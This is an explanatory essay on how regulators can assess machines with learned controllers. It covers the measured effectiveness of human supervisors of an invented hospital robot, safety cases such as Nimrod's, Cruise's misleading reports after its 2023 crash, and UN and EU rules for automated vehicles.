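Supervision costs less if one person covers several machines. Suppose the hospital puts one supervisor in charge of ten of its robots, which together make 50 requests for help in an eight-hour day. If each request takes two minutes, the supervisor is busy for 100 minutes, or 21% of the day. With 30 robots asking for help at the same rate, the supervisor would be busy for 63% of the day.

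A supervisor with no other work who divides attention equally between ten screens sees each robot only a tenth of the time. Handling requests reduces this further, so if an unsafe command does its harm within a second, the supervisor would be watching the right screen in about 8% of cases.

An alarm could direct attention to the right robot, but not if it relies on the same camera that missed the danger.

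Supervising a robot remotely adds delay. If the video takes a quarter of a second to arrive and the stop signal takes as long to return, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels another 50 centimetres. A remote supervisor who switches to an unfamiliar scene also lacks the background knowledge that the operators Bainbridge described came in early to acquire. Remote help is therefore much better suited to a robot that has safely stopped and can wait than to one whose arm is about to hit somebody.

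### What helps, and by how much

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of test conditions to measure how much particular changes affect take-over times.

| Change | Effect on average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Sound alert instead of a purely visual one | 1.41 seconds shorter |
| No handheld device | 1.33 seconds shorter |
| Second take-over instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Take-over request instead of none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
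| Driver can anticipate the take-over | 0.54 seconds shorter |

The figures for sound alerts and anticipation come from five or fewer studies each. The effects overlap, so a company cannot add them together. Practice helped people within the same experiment, which doesn't show that the benefit would last until an emergency months later.

Bainbridge recommended that operators either control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. She added that nobody can simulate unknown faults, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also thought that the operators of the most successful automated systems might need the most training, because they get the least practice at intervening.

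The evidence is mixed on whether planting failures helps people catch real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, improved detection, but they also caused more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting extra targets among the scans did not lead to more detections than having two people screen each scan.

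Bainbridge argues against making the machine itself fail more often, because the operator would stop trusting it. The hospital could instead show supervisors a few minutes of recorded handovers at the start of each shift, many of them unsafe, and tell them which unsafe ones they missed. A needless stop would usually do little harm, provided that stopping the robot is safe.

After the Tempe crash, Uber fitted a system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB said that the system and the return of the second operator began to address the problem, but it did not measure how many more hazards the operators noticed. Eye monitoring would have detected the Tempe operator watching a television show, but it is less likely to detect somebody who is looking at the road and thinking about something else.

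Uber also limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift and required a break after two. It had previously allowed up to four and a half hours before a break, but even two hours is four times the half-hour limit Bainbridge gave for effective watching.

Dividing the work between a person and an AI may be better than asking the person to check everything the AI does. In *AutoAnalysis*, human-AI combinations did better when the human and the AI handled separate parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that something else about those experiments may explain the difference. In the hospital, a nurse could hand over every hot drink while the robot delivers everything else. The nurse would then be doing a familiar job instead of watching for the robot's rare mistakes with hot drinks.

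### What researchers have not measured

A two-hour experiment with the invented robot would have only a 2% chance of including an unsafe command. Researchers therefore make failures much more common than they would be in use, which keeps participants alert and gives them practice. In 92 of Zhang and colleagues' 129 studies, the same people went through several test conditions, which tends to shorten response times.

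Testing supervisors at the natural rate of failure takes a long time. To support a claim that they catch at least 90% of unsafe commands, they would have to catch 29 out of 29. If one unsafe command occurs every 100 hours, the test would take 2,900 hours, or nearly a year and a half of one person's working time. Dividing it among 100 supervisors would shorten it to 29 hours each, but that is too short for boredom and fading skills to take their full effect.

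The nine-month breast screening study shows that long studies are possible. A hospital could similarly stage an occasional unsafe movement, with a dummy in the bed and an independent guard ready to stop the arm, and record whether the supervisor reacts first. The staged movements should include plausible errors, such as smoothly delivering the wrong cup, because experiments on convincing but wrong AI output have mainly tested people reading scans or résumés, who had no moving machine to stop.

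## How much should human supervision count towards approval?

By staging failures, the invented hospital could measure its catch rate, which is the share of unsafe commands that its supervisors stop in time. A regulator can then treat the supervisors like any other safeguard and count only their demonstrated performance, and it should give no credit for a promise of supervision alone.

### What a catch rate is worth

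The hypothetical controller issues 10,000 unsafe commands per million hours. A supervisor who catches 90% of them lets 1,000 through, or one per 1,000 hours. If every missed command does serious harm, the rate of serious harm is 1,000 times the limit.

A supervisor who catches 90% of unsafe commands cuts the failure rate to a tenth, which can matter alongside other safeguards. A guard that misses one unsafe command in 1,000 would leave ten serious failures per million hours. Adding the supervisor would reduce that to one, but only if the supervisor also catches 90% of the unsafe commands the guard misses, which may be the hardest to notice.

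The regulator should base the credit on the lower confidence bound, so more credit takes more staged failures.

| Catch rate to be shown at 95% confidence | Staged failures, all caught | Cut in serious failures | One supervisor's working time, at one staged failure per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 10 times | 6 weeks |
| 99% | 299 | 100 times | 1.2 years |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 1,000 times | 12 years |
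| 99.99% | 29,956 | 10,000 times | 120 years |

Without a guard, the hospital would have to meet the requirement in the last row of the table. Engineers can test a guard once a minute, but testing a supervisor that often would not show how well they catch failures that normally occur weeks apart. Even one staged failure per shift is more than twelve times the natural rate and probably makes supervisors look better than they are. A company can therefore realistically show that its supervisors catch 90% of failures, or perhaps 99% with a large team.

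Good supervisors can also fail the test, since a team that catches 95% of failures has only a 23% chance of catching all 29. The hospital should spread the staged failures across everyone who will do the job, including the night shift, because a perfect score by its most diligent nurse is weak evidence of how well her colleagues would do.

### When the supervisor and the controller fail together

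As with a guard, multiplying the two error rates underestimates the combined error rate when the same conditions make both the controller and the supervisor worse. For example, the hypothetical robots might do a fifth of their work at night, when the cameras work poorly in dim wards and the supervisor is tired.

| Invented hospital robot | Day | Night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 800,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
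| Unsafe commands | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Share the supervisor misses | 2% | 42% | 10% of working hours' staged failures |
| Unsafe commands missed | 40 | 3,360 | 3,400 |

If the hospital stages failures evenly over all working hours, it will measure a catch rate of 90% and expect 1,000 misses. There will be 3,400. In general,

rate of missed commands = F × M + cov(F, M)

where F is the controller's average rate of unsafe commands, M is the supervisor's average miss rate, and the covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together from hour to hour. Here it adds 2,400 misses per million hours. The covariance can also be negative, in which case supervision is worth more than the multiplication implies. Low sun that dazzles a camera may not bother a nurse standing with her back to the window.

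The hospital can avoid the error by staging copies of unsafe commands that the controller actually issued, under the same conditions. Four-fifths of the staged failures would then happen at night, and the measured miss rate would be 34%.

A catch rate also applies only to the controller that the supervisors were watching when the hospital measured it. If an update makes failures rarer, supervisors may miss a much larger share of them, as the luggage-screening figures showed. A supervisor who caught 90% of unsafe commands could at worst go from missing a tenth of them to missing them all, which would cancel out a tenfold improvement in the controller. After a major update, the regulator could give no credit for supervision until the hospital has tested its supervisors again. A new controller that issues a tenth as many unsafe commands would be as safe without a supervisor as the old one was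 with that supervisor.

### One person, twenty robots

Sharing a supervisor between robots lowers the catch rate further. Suppose each invented robot raises an alarm five times in an eight-hour day, at random moments, and each alarm occupies the supervisor for two minutes. With n robots, the chance that another robot raised an alarm in the two minutes before a given one is

1 − e^(−(n − 1)/48).

Suppose also that every unsafe command sets off an alarm, and that the supervisor stops 90% of those commands when free and none when busy with another robot.

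| Robots per supervisor | Alarms that find the supervisor busy | Catch rate | Unsafe commands missed per million robot-hours | Longest wait if all raise an alarm at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 90% | 1,000 | None |
| 5 | 8% | 83% | 1,700 | 8 minutes |
| 20 | 33% | 61% | 3,900 | 38 minutes |

The model slightly overestimates how well supervision works because it ignores backlogs. Its worst assumption is that alarms are independent. When the hospital's wireless network fails, all 20 robots may need help at once, and the last column then matters more than the others. A robot can share a supervisor with 19 others if it can safely stand still for 38 minutes, which a robot holding a patient's arm cannot do.

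The right number of machines per supervisor therefore depends on how often the machines need help, how long each request takes and how long a machine can wait. If the robots raised alarms a tenth as often, the supervisor of 20 robots would already be busy for only 4% of alarms, half the share for five robots at the present alarm rate.

### Five different jobs

"Human oversight" covers several jobs, and evidence that people do one of them well says little about the others.

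| Job | What the person does | What the maker should show |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous supervision | Watches all the time and steps in without being asked | Catch rate over full shifts, with failures as rare as practicable |
| Takeover on request | Does something else until the machine asks for help | Share of failures that the machine recognises, the slowest human responses, and safe behaviour until somebody responds |
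| Remote advice | Answers a question while the machine keeps control of its movements | That the machine can wait safely and will reject dangerous advice |
| Remote driving | Controls the movements over a network | Driving performance with realistic delays and camera views, and a safe response to a lost connection |
| Emergency stop | Presses a button on seeing danger | That the button works, somebody is close enough to use it, and stopping is safe |

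When a person takes over only at the machine's request, they can prevent only the failures it detects in advance. If a robot detects 80% of its failures in advance and staff respond in time to 95% of its requests, together they prevent 76% of failures. Faultless staff would raise that only to 80%. Regulators should give remote advice no credit for stopping unsafe commands, because the adviser may not be watching when the machine issues one.

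Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can reliably reduce risk only with the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. Regulators can check any of these jobs against those four conditions. For example, a supervisor with a broken stop button lacks the power to change what happens. Even with a working button, watching a fleet of driverless vehicles can be so dull that the supervisor's mind wanders, which undermines their self-control.

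### Rules that rely on people

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*). It requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, override it, and halt it in a safe state. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, a test, or a staffing ratio.

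It also no longer applies directly to most of the machines one might expect it to cover. An amendment in force since 27 July moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery rules by August 2028. For vehicles, the European Commission's *Article 109* says only that later rules must take the requirements into account.

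The EU requires human oversight but does not treat it as a reason to relax other requirements. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether human oversight is effective. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. An experiment would measure whether overseers notice and correct errors while monitoring the system for a set time. Experiments cost much more, need specialist staff, and may have to be repeated after an update or a change of personnel. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for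 example by running an experiment when the checklist results are unclear.

That order seems wrong for a machine that can injure people. The invented hospital could clearly pass the checklist with supervisors who catch only 27% of unsafe commands. Even a small company can afford to stage 29 failures, so the experiment should come first whenever a company wants its supervisors to count towards approval.

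UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance, relies on people more openly. It covers cars that steer, brake and accelerate while the driver supervises and remains responsible. It accepts that such a car may not follow every country's traffic rules, and says that the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". This is a legal assumption, and the regulation's own introduction gives reasons to doubt it. Drivers are likely to supervise a system less closely the better it works, and the monitoring equipment can detect physical signs of inattention but not a wandering mind. If a driver ignores the warnings, the car must stop itself.

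In January a UN working party endorsed an extension that lets these cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel only on motorways. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules…* (2026) that the car takes over more of the driving while the driver keeps all the legal responsibility. It adds that looking at the road doesn't prove that a driver is ready to act, and that, unlike the United States, Europe has no central agency to investigate crashes involving these systems.

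The regulation's own text supports the council's point about attention. The council offers no crash figures showing that the new features do harm, but part of its complaint is that Europe has no agency to collect them. The regulation also defines "controllability", a measure of the probability that harm can be avoided once a hazard arises. This is close to a catch rate, and regulators could require manufacturers to measure it with ordinary drivers, separately for manoeuvres that the driver starts and those that the car starts.

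In the United States, the House transport committee passed the BUILD America 250 Act by 62 votes to 2 in May. Under the bill, an advisory committee would recommend limits on how many driverless trucks one remote or fallback worker "may be responsible for without reducing the level of public safety" (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks is working its way through Congress*, in the trade magazine CCJ, gives a stricter interpretation, in which the transport department would have to set a cap.

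Time spent monitoring a truck would count as driving time under the limits on drivers' hours, which is sensible because attention fades quickly. But a single cap on the number of trucks per worker would be too strict for trucks that can always pull over and wait, and too lax for those that need a response within seconds. The department could instead set a maximum share of urgent requests that arrive while the worker is busy, and let each operator calculate its own ratio from its records.

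### Green's objection

Some critics think that requiring human oversight does harm even when companies comply. Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggests that people do it badly. Green argues that the requirement legitimises flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person in charge, and that it shifts blame from those who chose the algorithm to its operator. He would require the agency to show that its proposed oversight works before using the algorithm, and to monitor the results afterwards.

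Green was writing about government decisions, not machines. A robot's mistakes are often easier to see than an unfair decision, so supervisors may catch more of them, and testers can better measure how well supervisors do. But his point about blame also applies to machines. After the Tempe crash, investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, even though Uber's choices had contributed.

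Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence on oversight is mixed, and that better design can help. In one arrangement they describe, the machine proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set has only one answer, the machine proceeds. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, people and machines were more accurate together this way. A hospital robot could similarly ask a nurse which of two cups belongs to the patient, which gives the nurse a real decision when help is useful. This would not prevent errors when the robot is confident but wrong, because it would proceed without asking.

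The account by Sterz and colleagues also supports Green on blame. They argue that power, knowledge and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible, and that an overseer is effective if and only if they are morally responsible and well-intentioned. It follows that a well-meaning supervisor who could not have been effective is not morally responsible for the failure. A law can still make that person legally responsible, but doing so shouldn't count as a safety measure.

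A company that claims its supervisors catch 90% of unsafe commands has predicted that they will miss one in ten. The company should therefore answer for those misses itself and not treat them as misconduct by the supervisors. A regulator can write this into the approval.

### Supervision as a temporary stage

The best argument for human supervision is that it lets a company gather evidence it cannot get otherwise. Even a supervisor who catches a modest share of unsafe commands is useful for this, because people are exposed to the risk only briefly. But supervision cannot make a dangerous machine fit for a trial. With a supervisor who catches 90% of unsafe commands and no guard, collecting 10,000 robot-hours of evidence in the invented hospital would cause about ten serious injuries. With a guard that misses one unsafe command in 1,000, the expected number of serious injuries is 0.1 without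 a supervisor and 0.01 with one, if the guard and supervisor fail independently.

The trial can also measure the catch rate at the natural frequency of failures, which is difficult in staged tests. In 10,000 hours the controller would issue about 100 unsafe commands. If reviewers later find all 100 in the recordings and the supervisors had reacted in time to 85, the hospital can claim a catch rate of at least about 78%. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork with software agents in a biology laboratory, distinguishes this kind of later review from real-time monitoring and finds both necessary and both limited. Reviewers can replay a handover repeatedly, but their review comes too late to prevent an injury.

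A supervised trial without injuries shows how the robot and its supervisors perform together. To assess the robot alone, the maker has to work out what would have happened without each intervention by replaying the command on the real arm with a dummy in the bed.

Green's objection is strongest if the temporary stage never ends. The permit should therefore state how many robots may take part, what evidence would allow them to work unsupervised, and when it expires. If the evidence is still missing by then, the hospital should have to reapply and include its record of interventions and misses.

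## How can an outsider check the evidence?

When the trial permit for the invented hospital robot expires, its maker will return to the regulator with thousands of hours of recordings, test results for the guard and an analysis of the design. The maker knows this material better than anyone and benefits if the regulator judges it favourably. The regulator has to check it in weeks, usually with far fewer staff.

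### A safety case for the hospital robot

A safety case organises the evidence as an argument. The maker states a top claim, divides it into smaller claims that together imply it, and supports each with evidence. A good safety case also lists the assumptions behind each claim and a finding that would invalidate it.

The top claim for the hypothetical robot might be that software version 4.2 causes at most one serious failure per million robot-hours when the robot delivers drinks on two named wards.

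| Claim about the invented robot | Evidence | Assumption | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller issues at most 1.2 unsafe commands per 100 hours | About 100 in 10,000 supervised hours | Reviewers found every unsafe command in the recordings | A second review finds 30 more |
| The guard misses at most 1 unsafe command in 12,000 | 36,000 staged demands without a miss | Staged demands resemble real ones | The guard misses a command that the controller issued on the ward |
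| No single condition defeats both controller and guard | Design analysis, and tests with glare, dirty lenses and low voltage | The list of shared parts and conditions is complete | One condition makes both fail |
| The robot's load cannot seriously hurt anyone | Lidded, lukewarm drinks only | Staff follow the loading rules | A nurse puts hot soup on the tray |
| Stopping does no serious harm | Stop tests with a dummy in the bed | The dummy behaves like a patient | A stopped arm traps the dummy's hand |

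Multiplying the figures in the first two claims (1.2/100 × 1/12,000) gives one per million hours, which is the whole limit. The top claim therefore follows only if the other three sources of harm add nothing, and no test can show that. An assessor should return this case to the maker, who could reserve half the limit for missed commands and argue that all other harm stays within the other half. This would double the number of staged demands required to 72,000.

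The third claim is the weakest, because it depends on the engineers' judgement that they have not forgotten a shared part.

### What UL 4600 asks for

UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, better known as UL 4600, is a standard for assessing the safety cases of driverless vehicles and similar products. It prescribes the topics that a safety case must cover, including risk analysis, testing, software tools, data integrity, interaction with people other than drivers, and changes over the product's life. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the maker must keep a hazard log, a running list of known dangers, but may otherwise choose its own design process. The standard also has lists of prompts to help engineers think of dangers. According to the standard, these lists are incomplete and its requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

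UL 4600 does not set acceptable risk levels, as the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes. One company could therefore conform with a top claim of one serious failure per million hours, and another with a top claim of one per thousand. A regulator who requires conformity learns that the argument is reasonably complete and well formed, but still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

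Conformity with UL's safety standard for autonomous vehicles involves an audit by the company and an independent assessment. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reported that the independent assessor could be an employee of the company. UL says the second edition, published in 2022, revised the requirements on external and independent assessment, but a regulator should still ask who employs the assessor.

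### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in the lower fuselage. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, was meant to find such dangers.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the senior barrister who led the official review, concluded in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on the safety case. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fatal one, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many remained. The defence ministry's project team then classed the fire hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE's reports without reading any of them. The whole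 exercise took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books.

Those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. But the manufacturer had added a permanent air-to-air refuelling system in about 1989, the air force had been flying the aircraft harder since the late 1990s, and the fleet was ageing. Much of the 30-year record therefore came from easier conditions. Makers of learned controllers will be tempted to make the same argument by citing millions of hours of operation with earlier software.

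*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes faults in military safety cases generally. Their writers set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Many were consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. Auditors checked whether the writers had followed the procedure, but seldom whether the argument was sound. At the Nimrods' home base, nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft had contributed to the safety case, and few knew it existed.

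A weak claim is harder to find in a longer document. If an assessor gives each of the five claims about the invented robot a 95% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%. Another 200 pages on the guard's staged tests would make the document more impressive, but the list of shared parts would be no more likely to be complete.

In the *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) nevertheless called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", keep them short and readable, and have the armed services write them with their own operators and maintainers. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including one for a new independent airworthiness authority.

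His advice to write the case in-house needs some adapting for robots. Air force personnel flew in the Nimrod, so they had a strong reason to look for its faults. The engineers who build a hospital robot know the machine but aren't exposed to its risks on the ward. The nurses and porters who will work beside the robot should therefore help write its safety case, and the maker should pay for their time.

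### Looking for reasons to say no

A regulator can require the maker to submit, for each claim, the strongest evidence against it, including failed tests, staff complaints and dangers that engineers raised and managers dismissed. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose concerns Haddon-Cave shared, similarly proposed that a safety case should argue that the risks are under control, rather than that the system is safe, and should identify where they are not yet under control.

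Makers may respond by listing harmless problems. Before reading the maker's list, the assessor should therefore visit the wards and write down how each claim could be false. In the invented hospital, an assessor might notice a large west-facing window and ask whether glare at sunset affects the cameras. If the maker's document doesn't mention glare, the assessor has found a possible danger and a reason to distrust the rest of the analysis.

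The assessor can then settle the point with a confirmatory test. They wait for low sun, have the maker send unsafe commands that would move the arm towards a dummy hand, and watch whether the guard stops it. The test may take an afternoon. An assessor can usually test the weakest assumption directly, although no regulator can repeat all 36,000 staged demands by hand.

These remedies require someone good at finding flaws in an argument. Kelly observed that a safety case needs both a skilled author and a skilled critic, and that the critic is often missing.

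### Writing a claim that can fail

"The robot is robust" cannot fail an audit, because no particular result would contradict it. For the invented robot, a claim that could fail might read:

> The robot, running software version 4.2 and using the standard gripper and a lidded cup, hands a drink to a seated adult in at least 99% of attempts, at 95% confidence, on the two named wards under night lighting. The test consists of 299 attempts, each with a different volunteer. The robot passes only if it completes every attempt without a spill, a drop or a stop by the supervisor.

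A single spill now means that the robot has failed. For an outsider to trust a pass, the test also has to meet several conditions:

- **The maker fixes the claim, operating conditions and pass mark before testing.** A robot that succeeds exactly 99% of the time has a 5% chance of passing. If the maker privately runs the whole test 20 times and reports only the best result, that chance rises to 64%.
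- **The test record identifies the software.** A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the software files, changes if anyone alters them. Without one, the maker could test one version and install another.
- **The assessor seals the test scenarios.** The maker knows the kind of task in advance, but not which cups, beds and positions the assessor will use. Otherwise it could train the controller on them.
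- **The maker hands over complete raw logs.** These include every camera and sensor, not a selection of clips.
- **Abandoned runs count.** Suppose testers abandon ten runs because of "calibration problems" and then record 299 successes. If all ten were really failures, the results support a success rate of just under 95%, not 99%.
- **Somebody else repeats part of the test.** A second team may define a spill differently, or find that the robot works only when its developers set it up.

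If each of the 300 attempts lasts five minutes, the recordings run for 25 hours, which is short enough for an assessor to watch in full. The assessor should do so, because a single hidden failure would overturn the result, and a random sample of 59 recordings would miss it about four times in five.

The repeat test can be shorter than the original. A robot with a true success rate of only 95% has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 59 new attempts. But a robot that succeeds 99% of the time still has a 45% chance of at least one failure. One failure should therefore lead to a second full test rather than automatic rejection.

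### What Cruise told its regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, which General Motors controlled. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the taxi braked hard, ran over the woman and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

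She survived with severe injuries. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) explains that the software had lost track of her and did not detect that the taxi was dragging someone, although one camera partly showed her legs.

Cruise left the dragging out of its first accounts to its regulators. The suspension order covers its dealings with the DMV, the state's motor vehicle department. The *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) covers its dealings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses taxi services, and the *Consent Order* covers its dealings with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

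| Regulator | What Cruise told it on 3 October | When it received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Showed a video that ended at the first stop, according to the DMV | 13 October |
| CPUC | Said by telephone that the taxi had stopped immediately | 19 October |
| NHTSA | Left the dragging out of its spoken summary and written report | 3 October |

Cruise disputed the DMV's version and insisted it had played the complete video several times, but the California Highway Patrol, which was also at the meeting, supported the DMV (CalMatters, 2023).

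Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the CPUC. More than 100 Cruise employees, including some who briefed officials, had learned of the dragging before the meetings. Those who gave the briefings planned to play the full video without mentioning the dragging and expected officials to ask questions. Poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings. The firm could not determine which video the DMV saw.

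Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video on the first day, but left the dragging out of its written reports of 3 and 11 October and added it only on 3 November. A bad connection does not explain that omission. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video, which it had requested.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October. Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, reports that Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update. Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million and, according to Claims Journal (2024), paid the CPUC the maximum penalty of $112,500. SFist (2024) reports that Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million, and that state regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation.

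Quinn Emanuel reviewed over 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but none of the regulators. In January 2024, it reported that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead them. Later that year, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 fine and three years of conditions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The firm's report was candid enough to include many facts that embarrassed its clients, but a regulator still should not let an inquiry that the company commissioned decide what the company intended.

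The case shows why regulators need direct access to raw recordings. The taxi's software never detected the dragging, so a list of detected events would have omitted it. Only the video showed it, and in just one of nine camera views, so a regulator also needs staff with time to watch the footage. The permit for the invented robot should require it to send a copy of its recordings to storage that the maker cannot edit, and every authority involved should be able to open the same file.

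NHTSA's order later required Cruise to report every 90 days on its software updates, its safety measurements and the results that would make it expand or reduce its service. A regulator can ask for these reports in the original permit, before anyone is hurt.

### Who should do the checking?

A government engineer has no stake in selling the robot and may have legal power to demand the logs. But few agencies employ people who understand both learned controllers and hospital work, and companies can pay them more. Governments also have their own interests, as when the ministry that accepted the Nimrod's safety case needed the aircraft to keep flying.

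An accredited private body can specialise and spread the cost of laboratories and experts over many makers. But a maker who pays the assessor can hire a more lenient one next time. The regulator could prevent this by assigning the assessor and collecting a fixed fee from the maker. An assigned assessor could still be careless, as QinetiQ was when it signed reports it had not read, even though it was advising the ministry and not the manufacturer. The regulator should therefore also repeat a sample of each assessor's work and publish how often it disagrees.

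An insurer is a useful second critic because it loses money if it underestimates the danger. Those losses can be larger than a regulator's fines, as the reported settlement with the injured woman was nearly four times Cruise's three fines combined. But an insurer's willingness to sell a policy does not show that the robot meets the limit, because the insurer can accept a dangerous machine and charge more for it. Suppose the hypothetical fleet of 100 robots has one serious failure a year, five times the permitted rate, and each failure costs the insurer $1 million. A premium of a little over $10,000 per robot would cover the claims, and the hospital might pay it if each robot saves more than that in wages. The insurer also has no claims history from which to calculate the premium for a new kind of robot.

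For the hospital robot, the best arrangement is probably for an assigned private laboratory to run the sealed tests, while a government engineer looks for flaws in the safety case and makes the decision. The engineer's work need not be expensive, because besides watching the recordings, the engineer needs about five hours for the 59 repeat attempts, although finding the volunteers would take longer.

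Outsiders can do most of the checks above without the model's weights or training data, and a hash identifies the software without revealing it. These limits address the objection makers will raise, that outsiders could learn their trade secrets. The assessor can watch the recordings in a secure room, which protects both the secrets and the patients in the recordings. The public can see the claim, the pass mark and the counts. Cruise published its engineering consultants' analysis of the crash with confidential passages blacked out. Blacking them out is reasonable in the public's copy but not in a regulator's. If a maker will not show the assessor the complete recordings of a trial, the regulator should disregard that trial.

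## What do regulators require today?

Few regulators can yet check every machine with a learned controller this closely. The evidence a maker must provide depends on the kind of machine and the country, and many of the rules are new or unfinished. The rules for road vehicles are the most detailed. Robots that work among people fall under laws on factory machinery, medical devices or household goods, which can require very different evidence for the same robot arm.

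### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted two closely matching sets of requirements for self-driving vehicles. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that each belongs to a different treaty. UN Regulation 185 is for places such as Japan, South Korea and the EU, where an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries including the United States, China and Canada, which each decide how much of it to write into national law.

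Regulation 185 is not in force yet, so no company can hold an approval under it. The United Nations gave governments until the end of January 2027 to object. The regulation will then become law unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members have objected, and any member can still decline to apply it.

To get approval, a manufacturer will need a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding, reducing and tracking risk over the product's life. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft rules, the system must undergo regular internal and external audits. The manufacturer also tests the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and uses the results in a safety case. The authority can ask for demonstrations or more tests.

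The vehicle passes if it poses no "unreasonable risk" and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Some of the detailed requirements sound absolute, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". But Sidley points out that the rules contain no quantitative performance requirements, so the authority must judge how much evidence is enough. In a September paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, British officials also identified requirements with no instructions for assessing them, and assessment instructions that correspond to no requirement.

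One authority's judgement can affect many countries, because members of the treaty recognise each other's approvals. A manufacturer could therefore apply to whichever authority is easiest to satisfy. To make practice more uniform, governments set up a workshop where authorities compare how they apply the rules. It first met in October and will run until November 2028.

Sandhu and colleagues list a "prohibition on self-modifying AI" among the requirements, but the rules they describe only assume that the software does not change its driving behaviour by learning inside the vehicle. A company can still retrain the model at its offices and send out a new version, and governments have yet to agree which updates should trigger a new assessment. In October, the Netherlands proposed that authorities audit how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, so that the company would not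 need a new approval for every updated model. But a well-run company can still train a worse model, so the audit should at least confirm that each update passes tests the authority has already accepted.

The rules also have no specific requirements for end-to-end driving, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. Japan warned in October that it is hard to reproduce the behaviour of such a model or find out why it crashed. Japan proposed that governments first agree on the problems and then draft amendments. The group responsible will first meet from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

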